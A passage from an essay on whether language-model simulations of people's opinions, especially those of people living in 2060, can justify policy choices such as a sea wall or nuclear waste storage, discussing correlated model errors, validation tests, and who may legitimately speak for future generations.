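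These results are a reason to ask a model what share of nurses will favour the move instead of asking a simulated nurse for her opinion. Requests for percentages may also be less sensitive to wording. Daryani and colleagues, who used such prompts, cite correlations above 0.96 between answers to the original and reworded versions. Their models still gave answers that were years out of date, which rewording the prompts would not have revealed.

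### What the analyst chooses

Besides the wording, whoever runs a simulation has to choose the model, how much to say about the person, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model selects its words. Cummins tested 252 combinations of such choices by simulating 85 real people who had completed two questionnaires. One measured the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings about African Americans and European Americans.

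The two scores had a correlation of 0.26 among the real participants. Among the simulated ones, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate combination, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00.

The human figure is itself rough because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split the participants into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulations typically missed by 0.26. The average over all the combinations, 0.21, was also close to the truth. The method arguably did about as well as a small second survey, but a researcher who ran only one combination could have reported almost any result.

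Cummins then reanalysed a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, which had found that simulated Americans reproduced the pattern of associations between people's political and personal characteristics. The original simulation's match with real data was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Across the 53 new combinations that gave usable results, the match ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

A researcher who has real answers can look for the combination that works best, but this can also mislead. In one half of the 85 participants, Cummins found a combination that estimated the correlation at 0.169, close to the true value of 0.165. In the other half, the same combination gave −0.02, while the true value was 0.357. The procedure worked much better with the 500 people in the reanalysis, where the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

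The council can't do this for the nurses of 2060. An official who preferred the wall could keep adjusting the settings until the simulated nurse agreed, and could defend each setting. The council could prevent that by listing the reasonable combinations of settings beforehand and publishing the results for all of them. If the nurse favoured the move in 240 of 252 combinations, her answer would not depend on one official's choices, though it could still depend on something all 252 had in common.

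### The case for robustness

Philosophers of science have long debated how strongly agreement between imperfect models supports a result. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He meant that every mathematical model of a population makes false simplifying assumptions, but if several models with different assumptions lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one assumption.

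Michael Weisberg's 2006 article *Robustness Analysis* describes how researchers who find a result shared by many models look for the common structure that produces it, and then ask whether the real system has that structure. For example, many models of predators and prey imply that killing both indiscriminately increases the proportion of prey among the survivors. In all of these models, predators multiply by eating prey, and a biologist can check whether this happens in a real sea. Weisberg holds that support for the result comes largely from such evidence, not from the number of models.

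Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins's argument in 1993. They asked why, if every model is false, a result should be true because all the models imply it. The models may agree because they share an assumption, in which case their agreement reflects that assumption rather than the world. Agreement supports a result only if the models could have been wrong independently of one another.

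The objection is stronger for language models. An ecologist can write down the assumptions of two equations and compare them, but nobody can list the assumptions behind a language model's answer in favour of moving the streets. If four models agree, the agreement might come from a real regularity in how people respond to floods or from the same few thousand web pages about climate adaptation, and we can't tell which by counting the models.

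### How many models the agreement is worth

The earlier formula for the effective number of correlated questions, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), also works for models, with *n* as the number of models and *r* as the average correlation between their errors. It comes from averaging. If each model's error has variance *s*², the average of *n* independent models has an error variance of *s*² ÷ *n*. When the errors are correlated, the variance is larger:

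variance of the average = s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

The effective number is how many independent models would give an average with the same variance. Four models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 4 ÷ 2.8, or about 1.4. Ten would count as about 1.6. The effective number could never exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, however many models the council added.

Using the correlation between models' errors to count how many are independent can still overstate the evidence their agreement provides, because correlation ignores any error that stays the same from question to question. Suppose every model overestimates support for green policies by 10 points on every question and otherwise errs at random. The correlation would be 0, so a thousand models would count as a thousand independent ones, but their average would still be 10 points too high.

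### How often models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

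The same study had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, which is a matter of judgement rather than fact. The models' deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from eccentric human ratings, which make every model appear to err in the same direction. A faulty survey would have the same effect in a test of simulated opinion.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to predicting a poll. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two chatbot replies.

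| Models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small models with two prompts each, counted as ten (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models in the table come from three companies and were each right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Kohli found that rewording the prompt left the effective number of independent judges at about 2.2, and that step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. By a rough estimate, ten human judges would have counted as four to six independent ones.

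In Kohli's test, verdicts were still more likely to be right when all nine models agreed (91%) than when at least one disagreed (63%). But 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together.

A majority vote among models can still produce a wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84% of questions correctly, and the best single model answered 91%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared.

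All of these tests have known answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that research on AI forecasting has focused on accuracy, not on whether different models make the same errors. No one seems to have measured how correlated models' errors are when they forecast people's attitudes decades ahead. The correlation could well be higher than in the table, because models that lack evidence about 2060 may all rely on the same popular ideas about the future.

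### Similar stories

The simulated nurse also gives reasons, and several models might write similar ones for her. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response to a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

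In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this similarity arises because the responses answer the same request. They found that even pairs of responses from the original study that expressed different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Some convergence remained after they allowed for this, since pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

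A harder problem is that neither study has human answers for comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the responses compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may have been reproducing a human habit faithfully. Similarly, if four simulated nurses all mention their children's safety, the models might have picked up a cliché or what real nurses would most often say.

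### Agreement compared with real opinion

The 2024 campaign forecasts can be used to check whether models that agree with one another are also accurate. All nine model configurations that gave usable forecasts overestimated the share of people with a favourable opinion of Harris. Their median forecast was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the average of five polls. The nine forecasts for Trump were within about 10 points of one another. They were 5 to 8 points below two of the polls and above the other three, in one case by 10 to 15 points.

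The models' forecasts for Trump agreed with one another more closely than the polls did. Their errors were also smaller for Trump than for Harris, which suggests that close agreement was some guide to accuracy, though two candidates are too few to establish a pattern. The Harris forecasts are more troubling because all nine put her support above the polls. A councillor who saw them might have concluded that the polls were wrong.

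Parikh and colleagues asked the models for the results of the November exit poll but compared the forecasts with polls taken between July and October, some of which covered all adults and not just voters. This mismatch can't explain forecasts above 80%. Some of the nine configurations were the same model with and without web search, so the nine were not independent. Adding web search did not consistently improve the forecasts.

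Daryani and colleagues found a similar shared error for national values. The table shows how far, on average, each model misplaced countries on the two axes of the study's map. The average country lies 0.40 units from the map's centre.

| Model | Towards self-expression | Towards secular values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.118 | +0.067 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.085 | −0.046 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.043 | −0.049 |
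| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.000 | −0.047 |
| Average of the four | +0.062 | −0.019 |

Three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression, and none erred significantly the other way. Averaging the models therefore still leaves about half of the largest error. On secular values, Qwen's error was in the opposite direction from the others', so the average is closer to the surveys than any single model. Outdated information can't easily explain the bias towards self-expression, because most of these countries had been moving that way and old data would usually understate it.

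If the same bias carries over to 2060, several simulated nurses might agree that residents will care more about having a say in the town's plans than about physical security. That assumption could substantially change how the council judges a wall or a move. The council would see the agreement but would need a survey to detect the bias.

### When agreement would count for more

As with role-players, agreement would be stronger evidence if the models had learned from different material. The council could combine current models with ones whose training text ends earlier or comes from other languages and archives. A vintage model trained only on text from before 1931 can't have learned today's predictions about 2060, but it may share older assumptions with current models, which are also trained on old books.

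Different answers alone don't show that models are independent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) distinguishes the spread of a group's estimates from the correlation of its errors, and averaging is useful when that correlation is low. Forecasts of 65%, 75% and 85% are widely spread, but they are all too high if the truth is 40%.

Independence isn't enough either, since random guesses are also independent of every model. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. But a majority vote of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models from different companies. On a second set of questions, about the safety of replies, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

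Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to estimate each model's accuracy and the errors it shares with other models. For simulated opinion, the trusted answers would come from surveys that the models hadn't seen. A researcher could have several models forecast the survey results, calculate the correlation between their errors on each topic, and record any error that all the models made in the same direction.

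Suppose this showed that each of three models was right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, all three would be right on 34.3% of questions (0.7³) and all three wrong on 2.7% (0.3³), so a unanimous answer would be right 93% of the time. Now suppose the models answer half of the questions as if they were one model and the other half independently, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.5. All three are then right on about 52% of questions and wrong on about 16%, so a unanimous answer from them would raise the council's confidence only to 76%, from the 70% it would have with one model.

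These figures assume that each model is right 70% of the time, a rate that would come from questions about people who have already answered. Models have done much worse on questions where opinion reversed. If each model were right on only 30% of such questions, with the same correlation, a unanimous answer would be right 24% of the time, and the council would have reason to trust three agreeing models less than a single one.

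## What evidence could justify trust

The council could decide that nothing will justify trusting the simulated nurse, wait for a better forecasting record, or trust her only for some purposes. Each position has a good argument for it.

### The case that nothing could

A careful sceptic accepts that a claim about 2060 can be true or false, but denies that anyone can have good evidence for it now. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives the best support for this view, although it is mainly about experiments on living people and mentions future attitudes only in passing. It examines the common practice of showing that a model's answers resemble people's in one setting and then using the model alone in another.

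For this to be safe, the model must not have seen the test cases in training, and its errors must be unrelated to whatever the researchers want to measure. Suppose a model overestimates support for moving the streets by 10 points among residents whose homes flood, and underestimates it by 10 points among everyone else. If the two groups are the same size, its estimate for the whole town is exactly right, but its estimate of the difference between the groups is off by 20 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were correct 90% of the time. An analysis based on those labels was still biased by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

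Researchers can correct such errors if they also have some real answers:

corrected estimate = model's average for everyone + (people's average − model's average, among those who answered)

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of a town's 10,000 residents support a proposal. The council surveys 200 of them and finds 55% support, but the model had predicted 68% for that group. Subtracting this 13-point error from the original prediction gives a corrected estimate of 57%. The council cannot yet correct a forecast for 2060 this way, because it would need survey answers from residents in 2060.

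Researchers can also list every case they care about and test the model on a random sample. Its score on the sample is a fair estimate of its score on the whole list, even if it has memorised some of the cases. This doesn't help the council either, because it cares about a future case and can test the model only on past ones.

Evidence can be useful even though, as the sceptic says, no past success can guarantee accuracy in 2060. Weather forecasts are worth having, although nobody can include tomorrow in a random sample of past days, because there are strong reasons to think that tomorrow's air will behave like yesterday's. The council has weaker reasons to think that future opinion will behave like past opinion. It can still rely on that assumption where a mistake would be easy to correct, and refuse to where a mistake would be permanent.

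### The case for a forecasting record

Ghenis, who writes explicitly about future people, is more hopeful. Ghenis recommends making forecasts for stated conditions instead of dates, reporting the full spread of opinion instead of a single figure, and publishing an updated record whenever a new survey comes out. Even a good forecast would have no authority of its own, and Ghenis would prohibit using forecasts to override what people now explicitly prefer, unless voters had approved it. The choice of conditions is also political, since a forecast for a world of abundance and careful debate will differ from one for a world of inequality and polarised media.

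In the earlier calculation, one pass on the strict check raised the council's confidence from 20% to 69%, and a second independent pass would raise it to 95%. The lenient check would require seven independent passes to reach 81%, and independent passes over long horizons are scarce.

The measure of success also matters. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects that people had shown, but also produced effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so an effect in the models is little evidence of an effect in people, even though the 81% looks impressive by itself.

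Forecasts for conditions that may never come about are hard to validate against new surveys. Ghenis suggests using rich people today as a guide to a richer future. 67% of Americans in the highest income quarter accept same-sex relations, compared with 43% in the lowest. But richer people also differ in education and where they live, as Ghenis acknowledges. Being rich in an unequal country also may not affect people the same way as living in a country where everyone is rich.

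A better solution would be to choose conditions that will be met somewhere. A forecaster could predict, for each of 200 coastal towns, how much support for relocating homes will change if a flood closes the main road before 2032. If that happens in 20 of the towns, the forecaster can score 20 of the forecasts. That would be good evidence about how people respond to floods, though only over a few years.

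### The case for judging each use separately

A third approach, from the philosophy of science, is to judge whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Parker argues in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009) that when a climate model's output fits the data, this may confirm the model's adequacy for a particular purpose but not the model itself. Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020) defines a model as adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if using it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. Adequacy depends on the model's users, their methods and their circumstances, as well as on how well the model represents the world.

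In one of the article's examples, which resembles the council's problem, researchers wanted to rank water policies for the Rhine delta through the end of this century. They could not test their model directly, because at most one of their climate scenarios will happen. They checked whether it correctly placed past lake levels above or below the thresholds where serious damage begins, and whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by a plausible amount. The model also had to run fast enough to compare many policies within a five-year programme.

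If it is unclear whether a model is adequate for one purpose, Parker suggests considering an easier purpose that is still useful, such as showing what is possible instead of what will happen. The council could use its chatbot this way to find objections it had overlooked. Suppose the simulated nurse objects that moving the streets would cut off the night bus to the hospital. The council can check this against the bus map, and if the objection is correct, the problem is real whether or not any nurse in 2060 will care about it. The council has no similar way to check a prediction that 70% of nurses will favour the move.

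In the student assembly that Fulay and Roy studied, simulated small-business owners raised concerns about the cost of sustainability policies, and the students asked an expert panel about them. One student feared that the tool could become a poor substitute for inviting a wider range of people, and suggested that it list missing points instead. A list seems better for people not yet born, because it does not imply that anybody in 2060 holds those points. Other students liked the invented biographies because they made the concerns feel like a real person's problems, but this could also lead a council to give too much weight to a guess about future people.

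Even this modest use needs testing. Jang and colleagues think that simulated debates may help bring out arguments, but they could not test this because their surveys recorded only opinions. The council could mix the nurse's points with points from a public meeting and points from the same chatbot when asked for objections without a persona, then have people who know the town rate them without knowing the source. If the chatbot's points were rated as highly without the persona, the persona would be adding nothing.

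Users are often poorly equipped to check a simulation of other people's views. *Algorithms in the room* (Mills and Sætra, 2025), which considers AI systems that present the views of underrepresented groups, notes that anyone who knows so little about a group that they need such a tool is badly placed to notice its mistakes. If the tool and its users overlook the same thing, the users may believe they have considered everything. The paper is about living groups, and someone can at least show their members the output and ask whether it is right. For people born after 2030, no one is much better placed than the council to spot an error.

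In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the researcher Claudio Novelli describes rules for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. A party should consider what the group is for, how risky and reversible the decision is, and how closely the simulated voters are based on real ones. It may use the groups for internal brainstorming, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance. These rules also concern living voters. They give little support for using simulated preferences in the sea wall decision, because a persona invented from a short description is the least reliable kind, and a wall or a move is very hard to undo.

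Judging each use separately seems the best of these approaches, partly because it can apply the other two where they fit. The sceptic's demand for a guarantee is reasonable when a simulation would settle a vote. A forecasting record is the right standard when an official wants an estimate to consider alongside other evidence. When a simulation is used to list possible objections, the council only needs to check the objections.

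### Five claims and the evidence they would need

Suppose a national agency has to decide by 2035 whether to seal its spent nuclear fuel deep underground or keep it retrievable in a guarded store. The agency wants to consult a simulated panel of 500 adults living in the host region in 2060. The table lists five claims the agency might use such a panel to support, starting with the one that requires the least evidence.

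| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it | When the result could arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 2060 will need drinking water free of radioactive waste | Biology, and the same need in every society so far | Evidence that the contamination no longer harms anyone | Most of the evidence exists already |
| Support for nuclear power will be higher in 2036 than in 2026 | A record of ten-year forecasts that beat simple baselines | A survey showing no rise | 2036 |
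| Between 35% and 60% of adults born after 2040 will support it | Accurate ranges for earlier generations, made from information that predates their birth | A survey result outside the range | 2059 at the earliest |
| Most people will accept a storage method that nobody has invented yet | Accurate forecasts about past inventions, from information that predates them | A survey taken once people know the method | Unknown, and perhaps never |
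| People in 2060 would accept a slightly higher risk of leaks to keep the fuel retrievable | Accurate forecasts of real choices between risk and other goods | A vote or survey in which they reject the exchange | 2060, and only for the option the agency chose |

Claims about basic needs require the least evidence. Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, thinks we can reasonably assume that future citizens won't want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. We can't be confident that they will want national parks or, far enough ahead, that they will need renewable fuels. The need for clean water, like the nurse's need for a dry house, doesn't help us choose between the options, since both are meant to meet it.

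Of the claims about attitudes, the one about the direction of support has the most encouraging evidence, but simple rules have often done about as well as language models.

Simulations of adults born after 2040 lack a test on people born after the model's information ended. Researchers could run one now by limiting a model to information from before 2001 and having it forecast the views of people born from 2001 onwards, the oldest of whom are 25. The baseline forecast would be that these people answer as people of the same age did in 2000. The model would have to forecast the spread of opinion as well as the average, because a generation split evenly between strong supporters and strong opponents has the same average as one that doesn't care.

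Claims about things that do not exist yet are harder still, because the forecaster has to guess both what the thing will be like and how people will react to it. GPT-3's success with the pandemic is the closest precedent, though a narrow one. Researchers could also describe nuclear power to a vintage model trained on text from before 1931 and compare its forecasts with later polls. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so the model's training text should contain nothing about reactors. Researchers would need to write the description carefully, since words such as "waste" and "radiation" could reveal what people came to fear.

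The claim about leaks is the hardest to support because it depends on how much of one thing people would give up for another. GPT-5.4 predicted well which life story people would prefer, but with reasoning, its estimates of such trade-offs were off by 50% to 150%. An error of that size could reverse the agency's choice even if the model correctly predicted that people in 2060 would value both safety and access.

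### Testing a panel from 2060

Suppose 64% of the simulated panel favours the retrievable store. The agency first has to turn this into a claim that a survey could refute, such as "If the agency opens a retrievable store by 2040, 64% of adults in the host region in 2060 will say that it chose correctly." It also needs to forecast what people will say if it seals the fuel instead.

Neither forecast can be tested before 2035, so the agency needs a track record on questions that can be checked sooner. In 2027 it could publish forecasts for about 60 survey questions on energy, risk, trust in experts and duties to later generations, and have them scored every two years. Each forecast should include an 80% range, and an outside body should do the scoring. The agency should fix the prompts and settings in advance and use a model whose files it can keep, because a company may change or withdraw a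 model long before 2060.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) warns that output shaped like survey results is not the same as valid evidence, and argues for anchoring validation to baselines. The agency's baselines should include "no change", the past trend, and a calculation that lets older people die while everybody else keeps their views. One way to summarise the comparison is a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's typical error ÷ best baseline's typical error)

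If the model is typically off by 6 points and the best baseline by 8, the skill score is 0.25. A score of 0 means the model is no more accurate than the baseline, which the agency could have used for less money.

The agency also needs to know how quickly errors grow, which requires forecasts over several different horizons. Suppose the typical error is 3 points after 2 years and 7 points after 10. A simple curve through both is:

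typical error after h years = 7 × (h ÷ 10)^0.53

For 2060, 33 years after 2027, this gives about 13 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 times that far on each side, or about 17 points, so the panel's 64% becomes a range of 47% to 81%.

Most of that curve is guesswork, because it continues far beyond the longest test. Backtests with models that have older cutoffs could extend the tested part to 20 years or more. The curve predicts an error of about 10 points after 20 years, so if the backtests showed an error of 14 points, the agency would have to widen its range for 2060.

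Past reversals in opinion about nuclear power provide a good test. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* reports that American opposition rose steadily after the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and that public sentiment took more than 40 years to recover. An accident in 2040 could therefore still be shaping opinion in 2060. The agency should test its model on a mix of countries and periods, some in which opinion about nuclear power turned and some in which it did not. It should run each test twice, once with no information about later events and once with a description of the accident. A model that failed to predict the accident but correctly predicted its effect could still be useful for comparing scenarios.

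The agency could also test its method on today's children by forecasting their views at 18 and surveying each group as it reaches that age. People aged 8 to 17 in 2027 will turn 18 between 2028 and 2037 and will be 41 to 50 in 2060. This is a stricter test than forecasting the views of the whole adult population, because most adults already have settled views. The first people born after the forecasts will turn 18 in 2046, too late for the original decision but early enough to inform a decision to seal a store that is still open.

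The agency should decide in advance which results would end its use of the panel's figures:

| Test | First results | Result that would stop the use |
|---|---|---|
| Backtests over 10 to 24 years | 2027 | Errors at the longest horizons at least as large as the best baseline's |
| Past reversals | 2027 | Reversals predicted as often where none happened as where one did |
| Registered forecasts | 2028 | A skill score of 0 or less in two rounds running, or 80% ranges that contain under 65% of results over several rounds |
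| Today's children at 18 | 2028 | Larger errors than from assuming that they will answer like 18-year-olds in 2027 |
| People born after the forecasts | 2046 | The same, using the most recent 18-year-olds |

The cutoffs are judgement calls. Requiring more than one bad round makes a good model less likely to fail by chance, because 60 related questions may amount to only a few independent tests.

Ending the panel's use would also mean correcting documents that cite it. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* warns that even a simulation everyone regards as provisional can gain authority once it enters official documents, and that later models may be adjusted to match it. If a 2029 planning report cites the panel's 64% and the panel fails in 2032, somebody has to find the report and withdraw the figure.

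If the panel passed every available test by 2035, the agency could reasonably treat the 64% figure as a forecast with a wide range. The panel's registered forecasts would still cover at most eight years, so the range for 2060 would depend on the older backtests and on the assumption that the curve continues.

### Whether the answer would change the decision

Before spending years on these tests, the agency should check whether any plausible result would change its choice. Suppose a retrievable store costs more to guard, so the agency would build one only if enough people in 2060 were likely to want it. Suppose also that 55% of residents favour it today, and that a forecast of no change would typically be off by 17 points over 33 years. A poll alone then gives an 80% range of 33% to 77% for support in 2060, while the panel gives 47% to 81%.

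| Support needed for a retrievable store | Range from today's poll | Range from the panel | What the panel adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Entirely above | Entirely above | Nothing, since the poll was enough |
| 40% | On both sides | Entirely above | A reason to build it |
| 60% | On both sides | On both sides | Too little to settle the matter |

The panel makes a difference only when the agency needs 40% support, and only if the panel's range reflects its true error. If its typical error were 20 points instead of 13, the range would start at about 38%, too low to show that support reaches 40%. The agency can do this calculation in an afternoon, before it builds any personas. It still has to decide how much support is enough, because a forecast can't determine that.

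If the ranges leave the question open, the agency can look for an option that does well across most of them. Thompson argues that our uncertainty about what future citizens will want is a reason to protect their ability to decide. This seems to favour the retrievable store, which would let the people of 2060 seal the fuel or use it. But they would also have to guard it and pay for it, and a society in crisis might do neither. Sealing the fuel now would remove that burden along with the choice, so the principle only narrows the disagreement.

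### Accuracy and the right to speak for someone

Forecasts as good as a real survey would not by themselves entitle the panel to a vote. A pollster who can predict exactly how a woman will vote has no right to fill in her ballot. People can also have the right to speak for someone without being very accurate about that person's wishes. Doctors turn to an unconscious patient's relatives, for example, although relatives often guess wrong.

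The right to speak for living people usually comes from their permission and their chance to object. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a form of deliberation in which people write their own input, an AI agent acts for them when they are absent, and they can inspect and correct what it said. An adult of 2060 can do none of this in 2035. By the time she could correct the panel, the fuel might already be buried under several hundred metres of rock.

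Mills and Sætra distinguish groups that decision-makers overlook from groups whose interests they oppose. A simulation may help overlooked groups by supplying their missing perspective, but it can do little for opposed groups, because the decision-makers do not lack information. They may even use the simulation to appear inclusive. Mills and Sætra also point out that many groups want to participate and would not be satisfied with only having their views considered.

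Future people seem to face both problems, because officials forget about them and present voters would have to pay for their benefits. Thompson adds that elected leaders want results within their terms of office. A simulated panel might remind the agency that people will live near the store in 2060, but it cannot make the agency spend money on them. An agency that had already chosen the cheaper option could also use the panel to claim that it had consulted future people.

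*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* is meant to prevent this kind of misuse. Its conditions concern living communities, especially marginalised ones, and applying them to the unborn gives mixed results:

| Condition | Whether a panel from 2060 could meet it |
|---|---|
| The people simulated help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure | No |
| Developers check the results against what those people report about their own lives | No, until it is too late for the decision |
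| Those people receive the results in plain language and can formally contest them | No, though a human representative could do this for them |
| Identified people are responsible for each important choice | Yes |
| Whoever commissions the simulation does not control its validation | Yes |

For marginalised groups, the paper says that a simulation that cannot be validated with the community should be limited to populations for which validation is feasible, and that the official record should state prominently whom it leaves out. If this rule were extended to the unborn, the agency could simulate today's residents but would have to acknowledge that the results do not apply to people born later. That is too strict for brainstorming, where nobody relies on the simulation's accuracy, but it seems about right for a figure that would help decide what happens to the fuel.

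The agency could instead give the role to people. In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams discuss human representatives of the unborn, not AI ones. They argue that in ordinary politics, a representative is legitimate only if the people represented accept them. Future generations cannot accept anyone yet, but Byskov and Hyams argue that they could reasonably be expected to accept someone who knows from experience what their lives will be like and is motivated to act for them. They conclude that the best candidates are communities already suffering from climate change, because these communities know what droughts and floods are like and psychological research suggests that shared experience creates empathy and a desire to help.

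Byskov and Hyams reply to three objections to having people already harmed by climate change represent future generations. The first is that these representatives would favour the future at the expense of the present. Byskov and Hyams answer that other representatives would speak for the present, and institutions could balance the two. The second is that communities in need might prefer quick relief to long-term solutions. They respond that many policies, such as reducing inequality, help both these communities and future people, and that empathy should restrain short-term thinking. The third is that the worst harms are concentrated in certain countries, so other countries might have to appoint foreigners. They propose choosing representatives at both national and international level, since most countries have some people whom climate change has already harmed.

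The reply about quick relief is the least convincing. A family whose house floods every winter may sincerely care about the people of 2060 and still need the money now. The three objections also don't cover the difficulty that saying future people would accept these representatives is itself a prediction about the unborn, which nobody can check. Byskov and Hyams note that some philosophers would take such hypothetical acceptance to mean that a representative considers future people's interests fairly. That reading removes the need to predict their approval, but someone still has to judge what their interests are.

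A language model does badly by the same criteria. It has no experience of losing a house to a flood, and text about floods is a weak substitute for the practical knowledge that Byskov and Hyams have in mind. It also has no stake in the outcome, and whoever writes its instructions can change which side its output supports.

Byskov and Hyams limit their proposal to climate planning and prefer different representatives for different issues. For nuclear waste, the closest equivalent would probably be people who already live beside waste stores or on contaminated land. They know what it is like to rely on an agency's assurances for decades, as residents of 2060 will presumably have to. They grew up in a different time from those residents, so they may be no better than anyone else at predicting what share of them will favour a retrievable store. But they could question the agency in public, commission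 their own simulated panel, and reject its answers if they seemed wrong.
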